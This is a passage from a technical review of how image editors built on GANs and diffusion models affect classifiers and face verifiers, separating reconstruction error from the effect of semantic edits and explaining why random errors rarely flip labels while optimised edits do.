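Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also depends on the assumption that a classifier that labels the edited image G(x, a') correctly would also label the reconstruction G(x, a) correctly. Joshi and colleagues do not report the classifier's accuracy on G(x, a), so they cannot confirm this assumption directly. The assumption can fail when the edit cancels the reconstruction error, as in the earlier example where lipstick restored a label lost in reconstruction.

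The best defence of these experiments is that such a cancellation would have to happen ten times in a row. If the classifier's margin for the true class changes linearly as the attribute value of a single-attribute Fader Network goes from −3 to 3, then a classifier that is right at one value below the original and at another above it must also be right at the original value, which gives the reconstruction. Ten values drawn uniformly from this range will include at least one on each side of an original value of 0 or 1 more than 98% of the time. On this assumption, nearly every face that passed the test would also have passed after reconstruction alone. The gender classifier would then misclassify at most about 4% of the reconstructions from the age editor and about 11% of those from the eyeglasses editor.

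The true figures would probably be lower, because some of the failures must come from the edits themselves. A face with an attribute value of 3 or −3 may look unlike anything in the training data. The classifier may also have got some of the faces wrong before any editing. The same gender classifier is sensitive to some other changes in its input. Its accuracy fell to 41% when Joshi and colleagues searched exhaustively over rotations, shifts and similar geometric changes.

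The strength of this reply depends on the straight-line assumption, and there is some evidence against it. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the angles at which rotation fooled an ImageNet classifier and found that they did not form one continuous range. A photograph might be classified correctly when turned 10 degrees to the left or right but incorrectly when turned by 2 degrees. Attribute edits may be less erratic than rotations, since an editor blends gradually from one setting to the next, but this is a guess, and testing G(x, a) directly would be easier than establishing it. The claim that most labels survive reconstruction is probably right for the single-attribute Fader Networks and plausible for the multi-attribute ones. For AttGAN, the random edits provide very little evidence.

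The word "generally" is also hard to justify, because all of the random-edit figures come from two-class tasks on celebrity faces and from classifiers with the same small architecture. A classifier with 1,000 classes has many more ways to go wrong than one with two, especially when some of the classes are closely related dog breeds. Qiu and colleagues made a similar point about the optimised attack when they described its target as a "restricted binary classifier".

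Joshi and colleagues also tried one task with more classes, training an AttGAN to change the time of day in street scenes and using it to attack a classifier that distinguishes cars, trucks and traffic signs. But they showed only examples of successful attacks and gave no accuracy for random edits, so this experiment doesn't show whether the claim about invariance holds for more classes. They also recorded only labels, not how much the scores changed under the random edits, so "generally invariant" can refer to label invariance at most.

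### One network or three in sequence

The cascades are an indirect way to look for the effect of reconstruction error. If the error harms the classifier, three passes through an editor should do more harm than one. Joshi and colleagues noticed that the cascades produced blurrier images than the other editors, which they attribute to information being lost and reconstruction error compounding at each step.

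The age classifier's results seem at first to fit this explanation. Its worst-of-10 accuracy was 84 to 86% when one network changed three attributes together, and 68 to 80% when three networks each changed one attribute. A drop of 4 to 18 points is about what one might expect if blur and lost detail had begun to affect the labels. Skin texture and wrinkles are obvious cues to age, and encoders tend to lose such detail.

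However, the two groups of edits also differ in content. No set of three attributes appears in both, and every cascade changes the shape of the nose, which none of the multi-attribute networks does. Accuracy was 68% for the two cascades that changed the gender of the face and 80% for the one that did not. All three cascades have three passes, so the number of passes can't explain this 12-point gap, which is nearly as large as the differences attributed to compounding error.

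The number of passes explains the gender classifier's results even less well. A cascade that edited age, nose shape and eye shape scored 93%, slightly more than the 90% for the nose editor alone, so the two additional passes did no measurable harm. But another three-pass cascade, which edited eyeglasses, age and nose shape, scored only 55.6%, even though its editors scored 89%, 96% and 90% on their own.

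If these three networks caused failures independently, accuracy after the cascade should be about 0.89 × 0.96 × 0.90, or 77%. The measured accuracy is 21 points lower. For the age classifier, the same calculation with eyeglasses, gender and nose shape gives 71%, close to the measured 68%. So something about the combination is particularly bad for the gender classifier. Reconstruction error may compound from one network to the next. Exaggerated edits may also add up, so that a face with heavy glasses, a much older appearance and a distorted nose loses several cues to gender at once. Or one network may handle another's output badly, because all of them learned to edit real photographs.

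A better comparison would be to run each cascade with the attributes unchanged and check the labels after one, two and three passes. Any further loss of accuracy would then come from reconstruction alone. In the reported results, the gap between the two groups of Fader edits is suggestive for the age classifier, but it disappears in one of the two cascades used to test the gender classifier.

### Edited faces that did not match a stranger

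Qiu and colleagues tested unoptimised edits on a harder task, face verification. Their numbers measure something different from those for the gender classifier, although they look far more impressive.

Qiu and colleagues edited CelebA photographs of 1,280 people with a StarGAN that they had retrained on small, aligned faces. They chose 17 attributes, such as smiling and blond hair, that should not change a person's identity. They paired each face with a target photograph of another person, and an edit succeeded if the verifier accepted the edited face as the target person. Optimised edits succeeded almost every time at the most permissive threshold. To find out whether the editor could achieve this without optimisation, they also tested their method's intermediate images on four verifiers.

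The method begins with the substitute input mentioned earlier, which compensates for reconstruction error. The table gives the number of faces out of 1,280 that matched the stranger, converted from Qiu and colleagues' percentages. "Softmax" and "cosine" are the two training objectives they used for their verifiers.

| Image tested | ResNet-50, softmax | ResNet-101, softmax | ResNet-50, cosine | ResNet-101, cosine |
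|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Its reconstruction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| At least one of its 17 edits | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The largest number of matches was 4 faces, or 0.31% of the total. With two stricter thresholds, no image of any kind matched. Qiu and colleagues conclude that their attack succeeds because of the optimisation, and the control is a good test of that conclusion.

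These results do not show that face verifiers are invariant to more than 99% of reconstructions and edits, because the test measures false matches. Qiu and colleagues set the threshold so that a verifier would wrongly accept 0.1% of pairs of photographs of different people. Among 1,280 such pairs, chance alone would produce about 1.3 false matches per verifier, even if nobody had edited anything. Across the four verifiers, chance would produce about 5, and the reconstructions produced 3. For the edits, chance would produce between 1.3 matches per verifier, if all 17 edits of a face behaved like the same image, and about 22, if they behaved like photographs of unrelated people. The observed numbers are at the low end of this range.

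A low rate of matches with the target is compatible with a complete loss of identity. If an editor replaced every face with that of a random third person, around 0.1% of its outputs would still match the target and the table would look much the same, but none of the original people would be recognisable.

A test of whether a verifier tolerates reconstruction has to compare G(x, a) with another photograph of the same person. A change in the features that is too small to cause a match with a stranger can still cause a failure in this test. One of the verifiers had a distance threshold of 1.24. Suppose that a face starts at a distance of 1.7 from a stranger's photograph and 1.1 from a second photograph of the same person, and that reconstruction moves its features by 0.3. Moving directly towards the stranger's photograph only reduces that distance to 1.4, which is not a match, but moving directly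 away from the same person's photograph increases that distance to 1.4, so the verifier rejects the right person.

When Qiu and colleagues lowered the permitted rate of false matches from 0.1% to 0.01%, the threshold of this verifier fell from 1.24 to 0.60, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 98.8% to 92.8%. Since hardly any strangers pass at the stricter threshold, almost all of these mistakes must be failures to recognise the right person. A small additional change from reconstruction would be most likely to cause such failures at this threshold. Qiu and colleagues also found no matches with strangers there, because a stricter threshold makes matches rarer both with strangers and with the right person.

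Qiu and colleagues also submitted images to three commercial verification services and again counted matches with the chosen stranger. For two services, they used thresholds with a stated false-match rate. Microsoft's Azure provided no such thresholds, so they counted a match when the service gave a likelihood of at least 0.5 that both photographs showed the same person.

| Service and threshold | Original photographs | Edited photographs |
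|---|---|---|
| Face++, 0.1% false matches | 2.04% | 4.21% |
| Face++, 0.01% false matches | 0.51% | 0.53% |
| AliYun, 0.1% false matches | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| AliYun, 0.01% false matches | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Azure, likelihood 0.5 | 0.00% | 0.00% |

These are ordinary StarGAN edits without any optimisation. In four of the five comparisons, editing made practically no difference. On Face++ at the looser threshold it doubled the rate of matches, which might suggest that editing makes faces a little more generic, so that they resemble strangers more often. But the percentages fit only 4 matches among 196 originals and 8 among 190 edited photographs, a difference that could easily be chance. The originals matched strangers about 20 times as often as the nominal rate of 0.1%, so without them as a baseline, a reader would probably have attributed all 8 matches to the editing.

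## Classifier accuracy on images that were only reconstructed

The experiments by Joshi and colleagues lack a control that runs the editor with the original attributes and compares the target classifier's outputs on the original image x and its reconstruction G(x, a). For 500 faces and a deterministic editor, this takes only 500 additional images.

The input for "no change" depends on the editor. AttGAN receives the attributes the face already has, and a text-guided diffusion editor receives the original caption. An editor that starts from random noise needs several runs.

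The control splits the lost accuracy into two parts, much as the earlier equation split the change in pixels:

acc(x) − acc(G(x, a')) = [acc(x) − acc(G(x, a))] + [acc(G(x, a)) − acc(G(x, a'))]

If a classifier is 97% accurate on the originals, 96% on the reconstructions and 89% on the edited images, reconstruction alone accounts for one of the eight lost points. This split can understate the role of reconstruction. Suppose a face starts with a margin of 2.5, reconstruction lowers it by 1, and the edit lowers it by another 2. Neither change alone would have caused a misclassification, but the equation attributes the whole failure to the edit.

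Ideally, a study would report how many labels changed and how much the scores shifted. Most of the studies below report only accuracy, so the number of changed labels has to be estimated from the bounds given earlier.

### Regenerated backgrounds

In *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a partial version of this control. To measure how much ImageNet classifiers depend on an object's background, size and position, they used a diffusion model to edit 4,352 photographs of animals from 373 classes. To edit a background, their method adds noise to the photograph and removes it again over 50 steps, while a guidance term pushes the background towards a more complex or a simpler texture. A weight, λ, sets the strength and direction of the push. The control is the λ = 0 setting, where the model only adds and removes noise.

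The table shows six of the classifiers. Zero-shot CLIP was not trained on ImageNet labels and picks the class whose written description best matches the image. Adversarial training means training on images altered to fool the network.

| Classifier | Accuracy on originals | Points lost, background only regenerated | Points lost, background made more complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 96.42% | 0.69 | 4.86 |
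| ViT-B | 95.38% | 0.83 | 8.43 |
| ResNet-50 | 92.69% | 1.97 | 13.35 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 81.96% | 0.66 | 13.62 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 93.68% | 2.17 | 11.83 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 80.01% | 4.88 | 15.28 |

Across the 14 standard classifiers that Li and colleagues tested, accuracy fell by an average of 1.3 points in the control and 8.5 points with the more complex background. They call the loss in the control "negligible" compared with the effect of the edits. That is reasonable for most of their edits and classifiers, since the control accounts for about a seventh of the loss, but for zero-shot CLIP it accounts for almost a third.

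It is less reasonable for their mildest edit, which enlarges the animal as far as the frame allows. ViT-B lost 0.62 points from this edit, less than the 0.83 it lost when the generative model only regenerated the background. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the enlargement used 25 steps instead of 50 and may have introduced less error. But they show that reconstruction error can matter as much as a small edit.

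The control also leaves the animal, the most important part of the picture, almost untouched. At every step, the method takes the background from the diffusion model and the animal from a copy of the original photograph with a matching amount of noise. This noise is very faint by the last step, so the classifier receives practically the original animal on a regenerated background. The losses must therefore come from the background or its border with the animal. They might well be larger if the editor also regenerated the fur, scales and feathers that distinguish one breed or species from another.

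The drop in accuracy can also understate how many labels changed. ResNet-50 fell from 92.69% to 90.72%, so between 2% and 17% of its labels changed. For zero-shot CLIP, the range is 5% to 45%. The images are also fairly easy to classify, given that an ordinary ResNet-50 is only about 77.5% accurate on ImageNet as a whole.

### Whole photographs rebuilt by diffusion models

In *LANCE*, Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) used one model to caption a photograph, a language model to change a single aspect of the caption, and Stable Diffusion to edit the photograph to match. As a control, they inverted each photograph with null-text inversion and regenerated it without an edit and without protecting the object. They used 15 ImageNet classes, such as dog sled and howler monkey, for which classifiers are known to rely heavily on the surroundings.

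| Classifier | Originals | Reconstructions | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.86% | 79.86% | 74.01% |
| ViT-B | 85.42% | 85.42% | 79.00% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.42% | 85.24% | 81.18% |
| CLIP | 56.25% | 55.90% | 48.27% |

The percentages for the originals and reconstructions fit a test set of 576 photographs, which means that ConvNeXt lost one photograph and CLIP lost two. Prabhu and colleagues conclude that image generation itself did not cause the losses on the edited images, and for accuracy this is convincing. (The edits may sometimes have changed the true class, since people who checked a sample of 50 found the original label still plausible for 95% of them.)

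By the earlier bounds, up to 40% of ResNet-50's labels could still have changed between the originals and the reconstructions, though that many changes is unlikely. Some scores certainly changed. The true class was among ResNet-50's five highest-scoring classes for 552 of the originals and 554 of the reconstructions, so it must have entered the top five for at least two photographs.

Rebuilding the whole photograph reduced accuracy less than regenerating only the background, probably because the reconstruction was more faithful. Null-text inversion adjusts the process for each photograph until it closely reproduces that photograph. The control by Li and colleagues adds fresh noise and lets the model fill in whatever the noise has hidden, so it produces a variation on the background. The choice of classes may also have helped. If a classifier recognises a dog sled partly from the snow around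 it, it depends on broad areas of colour and texture that are easy to reconstruct.

Neither study measured how far the raw scores moved, but Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025) looked at this in *PRISM*. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on chest X-rays to remove a disease or a pacemaker. As a check, they inverted X-rays and regenerated them without an edit, then ran a classifier on both versions. Its labels were fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart, medical devices and no finding. They describe the changes in its raw scores as "close to zero".

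This is evidence of score invariance, but Kumar and colleagues give neither the size of the changes nor the number of X-rays. An average close to zero could also hide larger changes in opposite directions. They report one clear failure, the loss of the small text in the corner of the X-rays. The classifier does not need this text to recognise an enlarged heart, but a program that reads the text would fail on the same reconstruction.

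### Smiles, cars and very small pictures

Chai and colleagues provide the closest match to the face experiments by Joshi and colleagues. They inverted photographs with StyleGAN2 to combine a classifier's predictions over several generated versions of a picture, which requires the classifier to work on reconstructions. One of their binary classifiers, trained only on real photographs, identified whether a person was smiling with 93.6% accuracy on the 2,824 test faces.

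Chai and colleagues varied the number of optimisation steps in the inversion, which changed the size of the reconstruction error while the faces and the classifier stayed the same:

| Optimisation steps | Average pixel error | LPIPS | Accuracy on reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (encoder only) | 0.172 | 0.443 | 92.2% |
| 50 | 0.104 | 0.252 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 0.092 | 0.219 | 93.2% |
| 250 | 0.080 | 0.179 | 93.6% |
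| 500 | 0.073 | 0.152 | 93.4% |

Reconstructing the images with the encoder alone lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, or about 40 faces. The drop was 0.4 points after 50 steps and at most 0.2 points, or about six faces, from 200 steps onwards. Further steps brought the reconstructions closer to the originals, but accuracy had already almost fully recovered.

The average remaining error of 0.073 is about 9 of 255 levels if pixel values run from −1 to 1, and about 19 if they run from 0 to 1. The typical error of a single-attribute Fader Network was about 8 levels. A smile classifier can therefore tolerate errors at least as large as those of the Fader Networks with hardly any loss of accuracy. This supports the inference by Joshi and colleagues for labels on a simple face task.

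The classifier first averages each 4 × 4 block of pixels into one, which removes much of the fine error before the network processes the image. The result may therefore not extend to classifiers that work at full resolution, which could be more sensitive to that error. Chai and colleagues suggest that this averaging may also explain why JPEG compression, blur and noise had little effect on their face classifiers.

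The results were much worse for CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 × 32 pixels. An ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 95.04% on the test pictures to 84.68% on their reconstructions. Its error rate tripled, and between 10% and 20% of its labels changed. With so few pixels, a small error can remove a large part of an animal's head or a vehicle's outline. The inversion method may have added to the problem, because it first predicted each picture's class and then started the search from an average code for that class. A wrong prediction could therefore have led to a reconstruction that looked like the wrong class.

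Chai and colleagues also tested ImageNet and found that performance "degrades substantially" during inversion, but they give no figure. They found that accuracy tended to be lower on reconstructions than on the original images. The worst reconstructions were of images with unusual poses, detailed textures or complex backgrounds. In face images, the generator reconstructed text, large headwear and objects other than the face poorly.

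The original car dataset has 196 classes, which specify a car's make, model and year. Chai and colleagues replaced them with three broad types, such as SUV and sedan, because the reconstructions did not preserve the details needed to recognise the make and model. A reconstruction can therefore be detailed enough for classifying a car's type but not for identifying its model.

### Small text, small faces and tissue

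The newer editors work in the compressed space of an autoencoder, so their output always contains the autoencoder's compression error. *Déjà-VAE: Training-Free Consistent Editing* (2026), which is separate from Pandey's study of detectors, measured this error for several autoencoders, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.2. The reconstructions scored 28 to 37 dB against the originals, a typical error of about 4 to 10 levels out of 255. Reconstructions at 28 dB are no better than those of the 2017 Fader Networks, though the newer pictures are larger and far more varied.

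Compression affects small details most. *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP* (Becker, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes how the autoencoder of SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, replaces each 8 × 8 block of pixels with four numbers. A letter of 8 × 8 pixels may therefore have to fit into about four numbers, while a letter of 64 × 64 pixels has about 256, though neighbouring blocks can carry some of the information. The large letter can lose a little sharpness and remain easy to read, but the small one may turn into a different letter.

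*TokBench* (2025) tests these details in images reconstructed by ordinary autoencoders and by image tokenisers, which compress a picture into a list of symbols so that a generator can produce pictures the way a language model produces text. It measures whether text remains legible and whether faces keep their identity after reconstruction, grouping both by size. It emphasises small text and small faces because they are especially hard to reconstruct.

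*InsightTok* (2026) describes a score for faces that uses an existing recognition model to compute features for each face in the original picture and in the reconstruction. The score is the cosine similarity between the two sets of features, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. It directly measures feature invariance, with a fixed recogniser and no edit. Unlike the matches with strangers that Qiu and colleagues counted, it shows how well the original person's identity survives. But it compares each reconstruction only with its own original, so a high score does not guarantee that a verifier would match the reconstruction to a second photograph of the same person.

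Medical images provide a test in which fine texture matters for the label itself. *Pathology Image Compression with Pre-trained Autoencoders* (2025) compared the classification of tissue samples from original and reconstructed images:

| Images | Nine tissue types | Two types of breast cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 96.31% ± 0.20 | 94.89% ± 2.67 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 autoencoder | 94.36% ± 0.48 | 92.89% ± 2.51 |
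| The same autoencoder after fine-tuning | 95.73% ± 0.21 | 93.96% ± 2.77 |

For the tissue types, reconstruction with the standard autoencoder lowered accuracy by about two points, and fine-tuning the autoencoder recovered 1.4 of them. The two-point loss is several times larger than the variation between the ten rounds of testing. For the breast cancer types, the loss is about the same size, but the variation is so large that the loss could be due to chance. These numbers measure how well a fixed classifier tolerates reconstruction errors only if the classifier was trained on original images. If each classifier was trained on the same kind of image it was tested on, a fixed classifier could lose more accuracy.

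Becker and colleagues provide a small test with many more classes. They trained versions of CLIP that read an autoencoder's compressed codes without decoding them into pictures. They used SDXL-Turbo to generate a version of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. One model classified the generated codes with 81.7% accuracy. Its accuracy was 82.0% after they decoded the codes into pictures and encoded those pictures again. A second model scored 84.6% both times.

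So a full pass through the autoencoder did not measurably reduce accuracy, even with 1,000 classes. But this is an easier test than reconstructing a photograph. The images came from the autoencoder's own decoder, so the autoencoder could represent everything in them. The classifiers had also learned from codes produced by the same encoder.

### Training on reconstructions is a different test

Some studies train a new classifier on reconstructed images. Their results are easy to confuse with those for a fixed classifier, but they answer different questions:

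| Trained on | Tested on | What the accuracy measures |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | Reconstructions | Whether an existing classifier tolerates reconstruction error |
| Reconstructions | Originals | Whether features learned from reconstructions also work on photographs |
| Reconstructions | Reconstructions | Whether the reconstructions still contain the information needed for the task |

A classifier trained on reconstructions can adapt to them. For example, if an autoencoder always makes fur smoother, a new classifier can learn what each breed looks like with smooth fur. An existing classifier was not trained on these reconstructions, so it may misclassify them even though they still contain the information needed to identify the breed.

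Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, passed 100,000 photographs from 200 ImageNet classes through an autoencoder, trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on the reconstructions, and tested it on original photographs. They repeated the experiment after filtering both the training and test images to keep only fine detail (high frequencies) or only coarse content (low frequencies).

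| Pictures | Trained on originals | Trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 reconstructions | Trained on SDXL reconstructions | Trained on FLUX reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.0% | 70.5% | 69.7% | 70.6% |
| Fine detail only | 51.6% | 37.6% | 37.1% | 37.7% |
| Coarse content only | 64.5% | 63.1% | 62.8% | 63.4% |

Reconstruction lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 3.3 points on ordinary pictures, about 14 points on fine detail and less than 2 points on coarse content. This shows that reconstructions differ from photographs mostly in fine detail. The results also suggest that many classifiers lose little accuracy because reconstruction leaves coarse content almost unchanged, and coarse content alone is enough for 64.5% accuracy.

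We can't assume that a classifier trained on photographs would also lose 2.4 to 3.3 points. In Adamkiewicz and colleagues' main experiments, which used fully generated pictures, classifiers trained on photographs recognised the generated pictures fairly well, but classifiers trained on generated pictures did poorly on photographs. Much of this gap came from a lack of variety in the generated pictures, which should be less of a problem for reconstructions, but the experiments show that swapping the training and test images can change the results a lot.

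Dombrowski, Nützel and Kainz (2026), in *The Learnability Gap in Medical Latent Diffusion*, used reconstructions for both training and testing. They compared five autoencoders on four medical datasets and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, which prevents common diagnoses from dominating the result. These are their results for the autoencoder of FLUX.2:

| Task | Originals | FLUX.2 reconstructions |
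|---|---|---|
| Findings in CT scans | 0.255 | 0.242 |
| Skin lesions | 0.749 | 0.755 |
| Findings in chest X-rays | 0.263 | 0.247 |
| Congenital heart disease | 0.669 | 0.666 |

Across all autoencoders and datasets, Dombrowski and colleagues found no significant difference between results on the originals and on the reconstructions (p = 0.375). They conclude that the autoencoders preserve the information needed for diagnosis. A non-significant difference doesn't prove that the results are equal, but the differences in the table are small, and one favours the reconstructions.

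The one clear exception was MedVAE, a medical autoencoder. It reconstructed the chest X-rays at only 23.7 dB, and balanced accuracy fell from 0.263 to 0.205. Retraining the classifier did not make up for the drop, so the reconstructions had probably lost some of the information. After fine-tuning on the same kind of X-ray, MedVAE reached 39.8 dB and the classification results improved. AttGAN reconstructed celebrity faces at about 24 dB, close to MedVAE's figure before fine-tuning. A gender classifier needs less detail than a radiologist does, but the MedVAE result suggests that AttGAN's error may not be harmless, even though the error of newer autoencoders usually is.

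### Why the losses differ

The table collects the results for classifiers that stayed fixed, except for the tissue samples, where the classifier may have been retrained.

| Task | What the editor rebuilt | Change in accuracy (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling or not | Whole face, StyleGAN2, 500 steps | −0.2 | Chai and colleagues |
| Smiling or not | Whole face, StyleGAN2, encoder only | −1.4 | Chai and colleagues |
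| Ten classes of very small pictures | Whole picture, StyleGAN2 | −10.4 | Chai and colleagues |
| 15 ImageNet classes | Whole photograph, null-text inversion | 0 to −0.4 | Prabhu and colleagues |
| 373 ImageNet animal classes, standard classifiers | Background only, diffusion | −0.7 to −2.1 | Li and colleagues |
| The same animals, zero-shot CLIP | Background only, diffusion | −4.9 | Li and colleagues |
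| Generated ImageNet pictures | Whole picture, SDXL autoencoder | 0 to +0.3 | Becker and colleagues |
| Nine tissue types | Whole image, Stable Diffusion 1.5 autoencoder | −2.0 | *Pathology Image Compression with Pre-trained Autoencoders* |

Reconstruction quality is the best-supported explanation for the accuracy loss, because two studies varied it while keeping the task the same. More optimisation steps reduced the loss for the smile classifier from 1.4 points to 0.2, and fine-tuning the autoencoder reduced the loss for tissue types from 2.0 points to 0.6. Pixel error is an imperfect measure of quality, however. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the FLUX autoencoder reconstructed all four of their medical datasets more closely than an early Stable Diffusion autoencoder. But in experiments by Adamkiewicz and colleagues, FLUX was not meaningfully better than Stable Diffusion 1.5, with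 37.7% against 37.6% on fine detail.

The size of the relevant detail probably explains much of the rest. A smile changes a large part of the face and remains visible after a good deal of smoothing, while the text in the corner of an X-ray disappears. In CIFAR-10, the whole object covers fewer pixels than the mouth does in a high-resolution portrait, so almost every detail is small in absolute terms.

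The effect of class fineness is harder to separate from the other two factors. The number of classes alone predicts very little, since the loss was about 10 points for small pictures in ten classes and close to zero for photographs in ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The similarity of the closest classes seems to matter more. The most direct evidence is that Chai and colleagues merged 196 car models into three types, but they did not report how a classifier for all 196 performed on the reconstructions. A good experiment would use the same reconstructed images of dogs to measure a classifier's accuracy at telling dogs from cats and at identifying the breed.

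The loss in accuracy also depends on how the classifier was trained. Li and colleagues tested eight versions of ResNet-50 on the same regenerated backgrounds, and the losses ranged from 0.66 to 2.23 points. The adversarially trained version lost the least, although it was also the least accurate initially. The version that lost the most was trained on artificially stylised photographs, a method meant to make a network rely less on texture. If damage to texture were the whole problem, this version should have lost less than the ordinary ResNet-50, which lost 1.97 points.

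## Why random errors rarely change the label and optimised edits often do

Reconstruction usually changes pixel values by more than an adversarial perturbation does, yet it often reduces a classifier's accuracy very little. This is largely because the effect of an error depends on its direction as well as its size.

### How direction affects the margin

An image with d pixel values is a point in d-dimensional space. An error e is an arrow from the original image to the changed one, and its length |e| measures its overall size. Let m(x) be the margin and w its gradient, a list of d numbers that give the change in the margin per unit of change in each pixel value. For a small error,

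m(x + e) − m(x) ≈ w · e = |w| |e| cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and e. In the worst case, the error points exactly against w and lowers the margin by |w| |e|. An error at right angles to w has no first-order effect at all.

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost always close to a right angle with w. To see why, rotate the axes so that the first one points along w. The squares of the d coordinates of an arrow of length 1 add up to 1, and for a random direction each square has the same average, 1/d. The coordinate along w is therefore typically about 1/√d, and the typical change in the margin is

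|w| |e| / √d,

with a rise as likely as a fall.

A 256 × 256 colour image has d = 196,608 pixel values, and √d is about 443. So a random error typically has to be about 443 times as large as a worst-case error to change the margin by the same amount. If a worst-case error of 0.1 levels per pixel value, out of 255, were just enough to change a label, a random error would typically need to be about 44 levels. An error of 8 levels, typical of a single-attribute Fader Network, would typically reduce the margin by less than a fifth if its direction were random. Trying ten random errors would hardly help an attacker, because the most harmful of the ten is on average only about 1.5 times as harmful as a typical one.

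### Searching among a few random directions

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, analysed an attacker who has k random directions and may choose the best combination of them. The part of w that lies within these directions has a length of about |w| √(k/d). The smallest error that changes the label is therefore about √(d/k) times as large as the worst-case error. For a 256 × 256 image, this gives:

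| Random directions available (k) | Size of error needed, relative to the worst case |
|---|---|
| 1 | 443 |
| 3 | 256 |
| 13 | 123 |
| 1,966 (1% of d) | 10 |
| 196,608 (all) | 1 |

The attacker gains a lot from a small fraction of the dimensions, but very little from three directions instead of one.

Fawzi and colleagues proved the rule for linear classifiers and for nonlinear ones whose decision boundaries are flat enough. They also tested it on four networks, two of which classified ImageNet photographs, using 1,000 images for each network. When k was between a hundredth and a quarter of d, the errors needed to change the label were on average 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted size.

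However, a hundredth of the dimensions of an ImageNet photograph is still about 1,500 directions, while the editors that Joshi and colleagues used have between one and 13 attributes. With so few directions, individual results vary widely around the prediction. The flatness condition also becomes stricter. For k directions in d dimensions, the boundary's radius of curvature has to be at least 5d/k times the image's distance from the boundary, which is more than 300,000 times for three directions. Fawzi and colleagues plotted cross-sections of the boundaries and found them nearly flat between any two classes. But their estimate supports the condition only for k of about d/1,000, so applying the rule to a handful of attributes is an extrapolation.

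The rule may also work for some directions that are not random. In one demonstration, the directions were shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". There was one direction for every 228 pixel values, so the rule gives a factor of about 15. A combination of these copies changed a network's label, and the altered photograph looked the same as the original.

### Reconstruction error has a systematic direction

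An editor tends to make the same kinds of errors on every image, such as smoothing the skin and making the colours slightly warmer. If a gender classifier associates smooth skin with women, smoothing moves every face towards "female". These shifts do not cancel out across the test set as random ones would.

How much a reconstruction error changes the margin depends on cos θ, its alignment with the gradient. For a random error in a 256 × 256 image, cos θ is typically about 0.002. An error with an alignment of 0.02 is still almost at right angles to the gradient, but it changes the margin about nine times as much. Measuring the alignment takes little compute, since the classifier's gradient gives w and running the editor with unchanged attributes gives e. The reconstruction studies in the previous section report accuracy but not alignment, so we can't tell whether their classifiers tolerated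 the error because it was poorly aligned with the gradient or because the margins were large.

It would help to measure the alignment separately for coarse and fine detail. Any image can be split into low, middle and high frequency bands, which do not interact in the dot product:

w · e = w_low · e_low + w_mid · e_mid + w_high · e_high

Losing fine texture affects the margin only to the extent that the gradient w has a fine-texture component. Suppose the coarsest 1% of frequencies contain half of the squared length of w. A random error confined to these frequencies then changes the margin √(0.5/0.01) ≈ 7 times as much as an equally large random error spread over all frequencies. If the finest half of the frequencies contain only a tenth of the squared length, a random error confined to them changes the margin √(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.45 times as much as one spread over all frequencies.

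The frequencies a classifier uses seem to depend on the network and the task. *Beyond Compression* (2026) summarises earlier findings that standard classifiers often rely more on texture than on overall shape and can respond to fine patterns that people barely notice. It also cites an argument that vision transformers weaken high frequencies with each layer. If so, they should be less sensitive to lost texture than convolutional networks.

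*Plug, Play, and Fortify* (2026) tested ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on a task with very similar classes, using seven filters that remove fine detail and seven that remove coarse content. Accuracy fell much more gradually with the filters that remove coarse content, and the paper concludes that fine detail matters far more for such tasks than for general classification.

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) found a different pattern for ten broad categories. It trained the same type of network on two sets of altered pictures, which kept either only the low or only the high frequencies of the labelled picture and took the rest from another picture chosen at random. Both networks reached high accuracy on the training pictures, but the one that had to rely on high frequencies did poorly on new ones. These two results fit the idea that losing fine texture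 should harm a classifier of dog breeds more than one that separates dogs from cars.

If broad categories depend on coarse content, which networks are thought to learn first, then blurring should do relatively little harm to their recognition early in training. However, *Hypernym Bias* (2025) found no such tendency in a ResNet-50 or a vision transformer, for either broad or narrow categories. This is mainly evidence about the order of learning, but it is a reason not to assume that broad classes always depend on coarse content.

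Generative models also make errors in coarse content, not only in fine detail. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) partly noised photographs, regenerated them with Stable Diffusion 2.1, and exchanged frequency bands between each photograph and its regenerated version. A detector of generated images responded mainly to the low frequencies. It classified pictures with regenerated coarse content and the original fine detail as generated, and tended to classify the opposite combination as real. Adamkiewicz and colleagues, in contrast, found that reconstruction mostly damaged fine detail. The results probably differ because they only passed photographs through an autoencoder, whereas partial noising also makes the model generate some of the broader content.

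Errors in fine detail are also systematic. In natural photographs, the strength of each frequency falls off regularly as the frequency rises. Adamkiewicz and colleagues cite evidence that diffusion models often deviate from this pattern by producing too much high-frequency content. *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a test for such deviations that reduces the high frequencies of each image to two numbers, the slope and intercept of a fitted line. If a simple classifier can separate generated images from photographs with these two numbers, the error must follow a pattern.

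None of this shows how well a given editor's error aligns with a given classifier's gradient, but a method from *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) could help. It gradually replaces only one frequency band of an image with the same band of a second image and measures how strongly the classifier's output responds. Using the reconstruction as the second image would show which frequency bands of the reconstruction error affect the scores.

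### What Joshi and colleagues achieved by optimising

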